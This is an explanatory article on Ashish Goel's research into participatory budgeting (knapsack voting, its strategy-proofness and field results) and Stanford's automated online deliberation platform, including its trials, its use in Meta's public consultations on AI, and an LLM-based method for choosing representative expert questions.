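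K-approval can also give people a reason not to vote for their favourite. Suppose the budget covers two of three equally expensive projects, and each person again has one vote. A already has 100 votes, while B and C have 50 each. Someone who likes A best and B second should vote for B, because A will win anyway. Goel raised this problem in a talk recorded in Mechanism Design for Social Good's *Civic Participation I* (2018).

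In knapsack voting, each voter can select any set of projects whose total cost fits the budget, so the same person could choose both A and B. On the Stanford platform, an on-screen bar fills as the voter adds projects. Goel wanted residents to "grapple with the same decisions as political leaders", as he put it in Stanford Engineering's *How algorithms can be used to give more voice to the people*. Reykjavik had also used a similar ballot since 2012, and Madrid adopted one in 2016.

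The main theorem about knapsack voting concerns a version in which a project can receive part of its cost and each voter divides up the whole budget. A vote of $2 for a project counts as support for its first and second dollars, but not its third. The dollars with the most support win. Take a budget of $3, two projects, A and B, and three voters who want to divide the money as (3,0), (2,1) and (0,3):

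| Dollar | Voters in support | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| A's first | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| A's second | 1 and 2 | Yes |
| A's third | 1 | No |
| B's first | 2 and 3 | Yes |
| B's second | 3 | No |
| B's third | 3 | No |

The result is (2,1), and no voter can bring it closer to their own preference by misreporting that preference. The second voter already has what they want. The first has already given A the maximum, and any other ballot would either change nothing or move money to B. The third voter is in the same position with the projects reversed. If the city averaged the votes, the result would be about (1.67, 1.33), and the second voter could change it to (2,1) by claiming to want (3,0).

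Goel and colleagues proved that knapsack voting is strategy-proof, or truthful, for any number of voters and projects. The proof assumes that a voter's dissatisfaction equals the total difference, project by project, between the budget they want and the one they get. The first voter above wanted (3,0) and got (2,1), a difference of 1 + 1 = 2. Equivalently, a voter's satisfaction can be measured by the number of dollars their ideal budget shares with the result, which is 2, 3 and 1 for the three voters.

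The proof starts with a dishonest ballot and replaces one dollar the voter does not want with one they do. This moves one vote from the unwanted dollar to the wanted one, so at most one dollar of the result changes. If a dollar does change, either an unwanted one drops out or a wanted one comes in, so the voter is never worse off. Repeating the step turns the ballot into an honest one. The method also maximizes the total number of shared dollars, since that total equals the number of votes for the dollars it funds.

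The assumption is strong because it treats every dollar in a voter's ideal budget as equally valuable and every dollar outside it as worthless. Under additive utilities, where a voter can value each project by a different amount, an honest vote may not be the voter's best choice. Suppose the budget covers only one project and a voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. If A has no other support and C would win a tie with B, the voter does better by voting for B than for A. No reasonable voting rule can avoid such problems for every set of preferences.

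Knapsack voting keeps a weaker guarantee when each extra dollar for a project is worth no more to the voter than the last. A voter who knows how everyone else voted never needs to drop a project that is already winning in favour of one they like less. K-approval lacks this guarantee. Groups can still manipulate a knapsack vote by coordinating their ballots, and the additive model leaves out cases where one project makes another unnecessary, such as two playgrounds on the same street.

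Truthfulness also does not guarantee that the result is fair to minorities. If 60 voters want all the money for A and 40 want it all for B, counting dollar by dollar gives everything to A. In 2016, Goel worked with Brandon Fain and Kamesh Munagala on a stricter standard, the core. A budget is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that all its members prefer. Giving everything to A fails this standard, because the 40 could spend their 40 per cent on B. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) uses participatory budgeting as one of three examples of how practical democratic problems lead to new mathematics.

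### What real ballots show

In four elections in 2015, voters who had completed an official K-approval ballot could also try a knapsack ballot. The average winning project cost about 30 per cent less under knapsack voting. In Boston, the average cost fell from 27 to 18 per cent of the budget. Goel and colleagues also asked some voters which of two projects gave the community more benefit per dollar. The knapsack winners agreed with these answers better than the K-approval winners did. The difference was clear in Cambridge, but in Boston it was only slightly larger than the standard error of either score. Goel and colleagues did not claim that the cheaper projects were better for society.

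Lodewijk Gelauff and Goel later published data on 124 official ballots: 79 K-approval, 32 knapsack and 13 ranked. In 17 elections, enough people had voted by both K-approval and knapsack to compare their choices. The average project they selected cost significantly more under K-approval in 13 of these elections and significantly less in two. But voters' most expensive choice cost significantly more under K-approval in five elections and under knapsack in another five. People seem to pick an expensive favourite on either ballot, then spend the rest of a knapsack budget on cheap projects.

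The budget display explains only part of the difference. Gelauff and Goel took ranked ballots from 31 elections and worked out what each voter would have chosen with four approvals or with a fixed budget, if the voter followed their own ranking. The approval choices usually still cost more, even though both sets of choices came from the same ballots, cast on the same screen.

Gerdus Benadè and colleagues warned in 2017 that knapsack voting might be too much work for voters. The first timings, from Boston's 2015 vote, were reassuring, with a median of 61 seconds for K-approval and 70 for knapsack, though people had already read about the projects before reaching the knapsack ballot. When Boston made knapsack the official method for its youth vote in 2016, the median was 86 seconds for the same number of projects. However, only about a tenth of the roughly 4,000 voters used the on-screen knapsack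 ballot. The rest ranked four projects on paper by value for money, and the team converted the rankings into knapsack votes. Both groups chose the same winners.

The 2024 data give the criticism some support. Across 121 ballots, people took longer when there were more projects, more choices to make or more text to read, but they were no more likely to give up. Knapsack ballots, however, were associated with both longer times and an abandonment rate roughly four percentage points higher. Gelauff and Goel point out that cities that choose knapsack voting may also recruit more widely, and so attract more people who drop out. In the few elections where the software assigned the second ballot at random, fewer people abandoned knapsack than ranking, but the ranking ballot always followed a similar-looking approval ballot, which may have confused people. Gelauff and Goel call the question inconclusive.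 Organizers told them they choose K-approval because it seems easier for voters.

### Who votes

Aitamurto hoped in 2014 that online voting would bring in a more diverse group. In his 2018 talk, however, Goel said that rich people, white people and women were overrepresented in Vallejo, and that online voting made this worse. Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Vallejo Participatory Budgeting* describes the city's participants as representative by race, income and age. But it covers the entire process, including the volunteers who develop projects, so the two accounts may partly describe different people.

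The team tried to correct the imbalance with targeted advertising. For votes in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, it ran the same advertisement in parallel Facebook campaigns, each aimed at a different demographic group. In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* (2020), Goel, Gelauff, Munagala and Sravya Yandamuri sought to divide the advertising money so that each group's share of the votes would match its share of the population. According to Stanford Engineering, reaching additional Black residents through targeted advertisements cost more than reaching them by advertising to everyone.

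A much larger imbalance appeared in Austin, Texas, in 2020, when the city asked residents about its entire budget. Fewer than 40 people a day responded until a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May. Responses then rose to more than 3,300 a day. People aged 18 to 34 gave 72 per cent of them, more than double their share of the population. The city had received 37,006 responses by 1 July, and 91.5 per cent favoured some cut to the police budget, according to *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023).

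Nearly half the respondents asked for a 5 per cent cut to the police budget, the largest the survey allowed. The knapsack count, which works like a median and also has to balance the whole budget, produced a cut of 2.88 per cent. Adjusting for age reduced this only to 2.24 per cent, and police was still the only department that residents wanted to cut. The team found little sign of a centrally organized campaign, and most responses appeared to come from within Austin. The city council went further than the survey, cutting $21 million and moving $130 million to civilian functions, but it is unclear how much the survey influenced its decision.

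Goel was not sure that the team should have adjusted for age. A balanced sample may represent the city better, but it gives less weight to people who cared enough to respond. Age, race and sex can also miss important minorities. In Finland, the opponents of wider snowmobile access were a coalition of women, environmentalists and landowners that no demographic category would have identified. Goel's team has therefore looked for "opinion minorities", groups who vote alike whatever their background, so that officials can see their views alongside the overall result.

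## The online deliberation platform and public input on AI, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Goel's team began building software for Deliberative Polling, which surveys a representative sample before and after participants discuss an issue using balanced materials, unlike a budget ballot, which records only the views people bring to it. James Fishkin, a Stanford professor of communication, introduced the method in the 1990s to estimate what the public would think if it could consider a question under good conditions. Typically, 200 to 300 people meet for several days, talk in small groups and question a panel of experts. Trained moderators keep the discussion going but do not give opinions, correct false statements or seek agreement. The result is the difference between the two surveys, not a joint decision.

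Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford held more than 50 of these events in person between 1990 and 2017, on subjects from energy policy in Texas to constitutional change in Mongolia. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) think the cost of travel, venues and moderator training is reason enough to try holding them online. An ordinary video call removes the need for travel but not for moderators, since 300 people in groups of ten still need 30 moderators, so the team wanted groups that could run themselves. Sukolsak Sakshuwong gave a broader reason in the Brown Institute's *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile*: many people see the Internet as a source of division, and the team believed it could build a place for civil discussion.

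Fishkin supplied the platform's method. Lodewijk Gelauff managed the product and its design, and Sakshuwong designed the software and wrote its core in the early years. Alice Siu, the associate director of Fishkin's laboratory, arranged many of the partnerships, told the developers what users needed, and provides the platform's voice in English and Chinese. Kamesh Munagala contributed early ideas and helped with grants. Goel oversaw the project and raised money for it, and more than a dozen students worked on the code and research.

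### How a session works

Participants join through a web browser, and the software assigns them at random to rooms of 8 to 15 people as they arrive. Latecomers tend to end up together in the last rooms, so the assignment is not perfectly random. After introductions, each group works through three to six agenda items. Organizers vet arguments for and against each proposal in advance, and the software displays them when the group reaches that item. The software does no fact-checking.

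All microphones start muted. Anyone who clicks "Request to Speak" gets 45 seconds, or joins a queue that everyone can see. An urgent interruption lasts 15 seconds and stops the speaker's clock. The team also tried a weighted queue, which divided speaking time slightly more equally, but early testers preferred the simple queue because they could see how it worked.

A speaking nudge is a private on-screen prompt that encourages a quiet participant to speak. The software sends one to anyone who has been silent for a set time, usually three minutes, and to the whole room after 20 seconds of silence. A human moderator would have to call on a shy person in front of everyone. Since 2022, some nudges have mentioned an argument the group has hardly discussed. The software also skips some nudges at random so researchers can compare what people do with and without one.

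Any participant can call a private vote to move to the next agenda item, which passes if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, agree. The software then divides the remaining time among the items left. For example, if a group with 60 minutes for three equally important items finishes the first in 12 minutes, the other two get 24 minutes each. If the group doesn't vote to move on, the software ends the discussion of an item at 120 per cent of its allotted time, or at 100 per cent for the last item. Goel told Stanford HAI in early 2020 that the agenda tools "aren't perfect yet", and the team added these automatic limits that April.

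In the last 15 minutes, each person can propose a question for the experts. The group ranks the questions by Borda count, edits them starting with the highest-ranked, and then chooses two in separate votes. Knowing the first result before the second vote helps the group avoid sending two versions of the same question.

The rooms have no human moderator, but staff can watch any room unseen, message a participant, or bar someone from speaking. The software transcribes the discussion and scores it for abusive language. When it detects possible abusive language, it asks the uninvolved participants for their opinion and passes the case to a supervisor, who decides what to do.

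### Tests against human moderators

*Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023), a chapter in a Routledge handbook, compares a Japanese Deliberative Poll on the platform with an earlier in-person poll on a very similar topic. The platform performed on par with the human moderators, and there were preliminary signs that it narrowed the gap between men's and women's participation. The online poll appears to be the April 2020 event in which 157 people discussed solar power in Tokyo. Because the study compares different people at different times, it cannot isolate the effect of the moderation. The researchers were also testing their own platform.

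A Finnish trial in November 2023 provides better evidence. Researchers at Åbo Akademi and Tampere universities invited 30,000 Finns to discuss four citizens' initiatives on drugs and fuel taxes (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2024, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*). Of the 2,333 who volunteered, 671 took part. A lottery assigned 237 to the Stanford platform, 234 to online groups with human moderators, and 200 to a Helsinki hotel, where the same moderators led discussions in person. The three settings let the researchers separate the effect of meeting online from the effect of removing the human moderator. Fishkin and Siu belonged to the project, but Goel did not. Åbo Akademi's foundation, the Finnish parliament and the public innovation fund Sitra funded it.

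Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode* that people in all three settings learned about the issues, moved in the same direction and became less polarized, though the size of the changes differed slightly. Among all 671 participants, average support for a trial of supervised drug-use rooms rose from 5.5 to 6.2 on a 0-to-10 scale. Kaisa Herne also said that automated moderation costs considerably less, Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*.

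The comparison has a small flaw because the human-moderated online groups used Zoom, so any difference between them and the automated groups could come from the moderator or from the rest of the software. Similar changes of opinion do not prove that the conversations were equally good. The researchers have published their report and presented the work at a conference, but the full study was still under review in 2026.

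In May 2025, a randomized trial in Nepal compared online and in-person discussion of agricultural policy, with 268 people on the platform. The trial used audio without video and a different final phase. Gelauff and colleagues say that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" there, despite more technical difficulties. This study was also under review, and its technical report predates peer review.

The Nepal trial also took place during a software fault. From February 2025 to February 2026, the platform logged speaking nudges as shown but did not display them. The fault affected up to 13 of the platform's 54 large deliberations, with nearly 6,400 participants. A study that compared "shown" with skipped nudges in those months would find no effect, because nobody in either group saw one. Nudges also cannot explain any balance in who spoke or which arguments came up during that period. If the Nepal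 results hold up in review, they will suggest that the queue and agenda can produce similar changes of opinion without nudges. The Japanese and Finnish tests took place before the fault.

Online events have drawbacks even where the surveys agree. In the 2026 chapter, the platform's designers say they have not managed to reproduce the coffee breaks and shared meals where participants get to know one another. They also find that people who commit easily to an online event may not turn up or stay. At a large event in October 2023, people assigned to rooms spent an average of two of the 3.8 scheduled hours there, partly because some groups finished early. Meeting from home helps carers and people who cannot travel, but it can exclude those without a quiet room, a good connection or confidence with computers. Training and money for childcare, Internet access or a rented room can help.

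### Public consultations on AI

More than 30,000 people had used the platform by December 2025. The largest event, in December 2022, had 7,863 participants from 32 countries, who discussed bullying in the virtual worlds that Meta calls the metaverse. Also in 2022, participants in a Norwegian study by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues discussed using AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. They became more supportive of these uses as they learned about them. The researchers compared two groups that discussed different topics on the platform, so willingness to join online events could not explain the result.

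Four later events were about AI products and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models:

| Date | Subject | Countries | People assigned to rooms |
|---|---|---|---:|
| October 2023 | Generative AI and chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,602 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 911 |
| November 2025 | AI agents | India, United States | 535 |
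| November 2025 | Frontier AI and AI wearables | India, United States | 600 |

These counts include people who left early or skipped a survey. For the 2023 event, the published results cover 1,545 people.

Meta held the first two as part of its Community Forums, through which it seeks public input on its products. Fishkin's laboratory ran the polling with Meta, and in 2023 also with the Behavioural Insights Team. Goel's team supplied the platform. Goel co-authored the 2023 report but not the 2024 one.

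In 2023, participants answered questions such as whether chatbots should be human-like, use people's past conversations, or serve as romantic partners. Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses Fishkin's laboratory, reported that participants viewed AI more positively afterwards and that the views of AI users and non-users had moved closer together. Each country had a control group that did not deliberate, so the event probably caused these changes. However, a control group cannot show whether the briefing materials were balanced, which matters more when a company that sells AI helps run the event.

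In 2024, participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what the agents remember. They also preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardized ones, and favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

Meta's documented response has been more about the forums than about its products. It promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to support outside researchers who study the data. Fishkin's laboratory was to hold calls with past participants to tell them what Meta had done. Stanford CDDRL does not name any feature that Meta changed because of a forum. Fishkin's laboratory published reports on both November 2025 events, which took place while the nudges were not appearing.

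### Which questions reach the experts

Hundreds of people may propose questions at such an event, but the experts have time for perhaps ten. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) devised a way to check whether the chosen questions represent the people who proposed them. Goel co-authored the paper, which appeared in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference in 2026.

The check uses a standard from social choice called justified representation. If n people share k questions, any group of at least n/k people with a common concern deserves one of them. To estimate what each person cares about, the program uses a language model to turn every question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A person's score for a question is the similarity between that question and the one they proposed. Their score for a slate, the set of questions put to the panel, is their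 highest score for any question in it.

A group has a complaint if a proposed question left off the slate gets a higher score from every member than any member gives the slate. The paper's measure is the size of the largest such group divided by n/k. A value below 1 means no group large enough to deserve a question has a complaint.

Suppose 12 people share a slate of three questions, so any four with a common concern deserve one. Five people asked about cost. Each of the five scores a certain cost question above 0.7, and none scores the slate above 0.6. The value is 5/4 = 1.25, so the slate fails. With only three such people, the value would be 0.75 and the slate would pass.

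The program can measure the largest group with a complaint without examining each of the thousands of groups that twelve people can form. For every proposed question, it uses each person's score for the slate as a cut-off and counts the people who score the question above the cut-off and the slate at or below it. The highest count is the size of the largest group. By sorting the scores first, De and colleagues made this fast enough to use during an event.

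They applied the measure to 12 past panels, eight from an American event on democratic reform and four from Meta's forums of 2023 and 2024. (They list Brazil instead of Turkey among the 2024 countries.) They compared the moderators' slates with random ones, with an optimization program that picked the most representative set of participants' own questions, and with new questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. These are the averages over the 12 panels:

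| Method | Average value (lower is better) | Panels with a value below 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random choice | 1.25 | 0 |
| Human moderators | 1.10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 slates | 0.82 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 slates | 0.44 | 12 |
| Optimization | 0.37 | 12 |

At the first American panel, there were 57 proposed questions for eight places, so a group of about seven people deserved a question. The moderators' slate left a group of six with a complaint, while the optimized slate left a group of three.

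Optimization and the best GPT-4o slate have an advantage, because optimization minimizes the measure that the researchers used to judge the slates, and the best GPT-4o slate was chosen from 100 attempts by that measure. The average GPT-4o slate is a fairer comparison. It did better than the moderators on ten of the 12 panels, though barely on two of those. The moderators did worse than random choice on three panels. The best GPT-4o slate did better than optimization on three panels, equally well on three and worse on six, including all four Meta panels, which had the most questions.

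Moderators also have aims that the measure leaves out. They may drop a popular question because the briefing has already answered it, or choose an unusual one because it will start a good discussion. The similarity scores are only a proxy for people's interests. De and colleagues found that the scores were good at identifying duplicates among pairs of questions from the website Quora, but did not test them on the participants. The measure also leaves out anyone who proposed no question. De and colleagues disclose that three of the six authors worked at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, so Meta's staff helped to evaluate part of Meta's own consultations.

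The platform has offered this tool since April 2025. An organizer can prepare a slate of questions within minutes, using participants' own words or AI-written summaries, and send everyone straight to the panel before they leave. The moderator can also see which participants asked something similar and mention them when asking the question.

### Goel's statements on AI and present posts

In the 2026 chapter, Goel, Gelauff and Sakshuwong write that AI should "enhance human agency in deliberation, rather than replace it". They accept AI more readily before and after a discussion than during it. It can draft an agenda beforehand for experts to check and analyze the results afterward, but in a live discussion they want a person to approve most of its interventions. Some other researchers have used language models to steer conversations or write a group's consensus statement.

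These views concern how to run a discussion. Goel does not discuss the risks of advanced AI, or alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), on his web page or in his Stanford profile. Supplying a platform for debates on AI does not commit him to a position on either.

Goel chairs his department, holds the Stanford W. Ascherman, MD professorship in the School of Engineering, and is a professor of computer science by courtesy. He is also faculty director of Stanford Openlab, according to his Stanford University page, and a faculty affiliate of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to an undated biography on the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Our Team* page, he advises the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase on technology. He and Siu have taught a summer course on AI and deliberative democracy, and he is due to teach a course on the fundamentals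 of agentic systems in early 2027.
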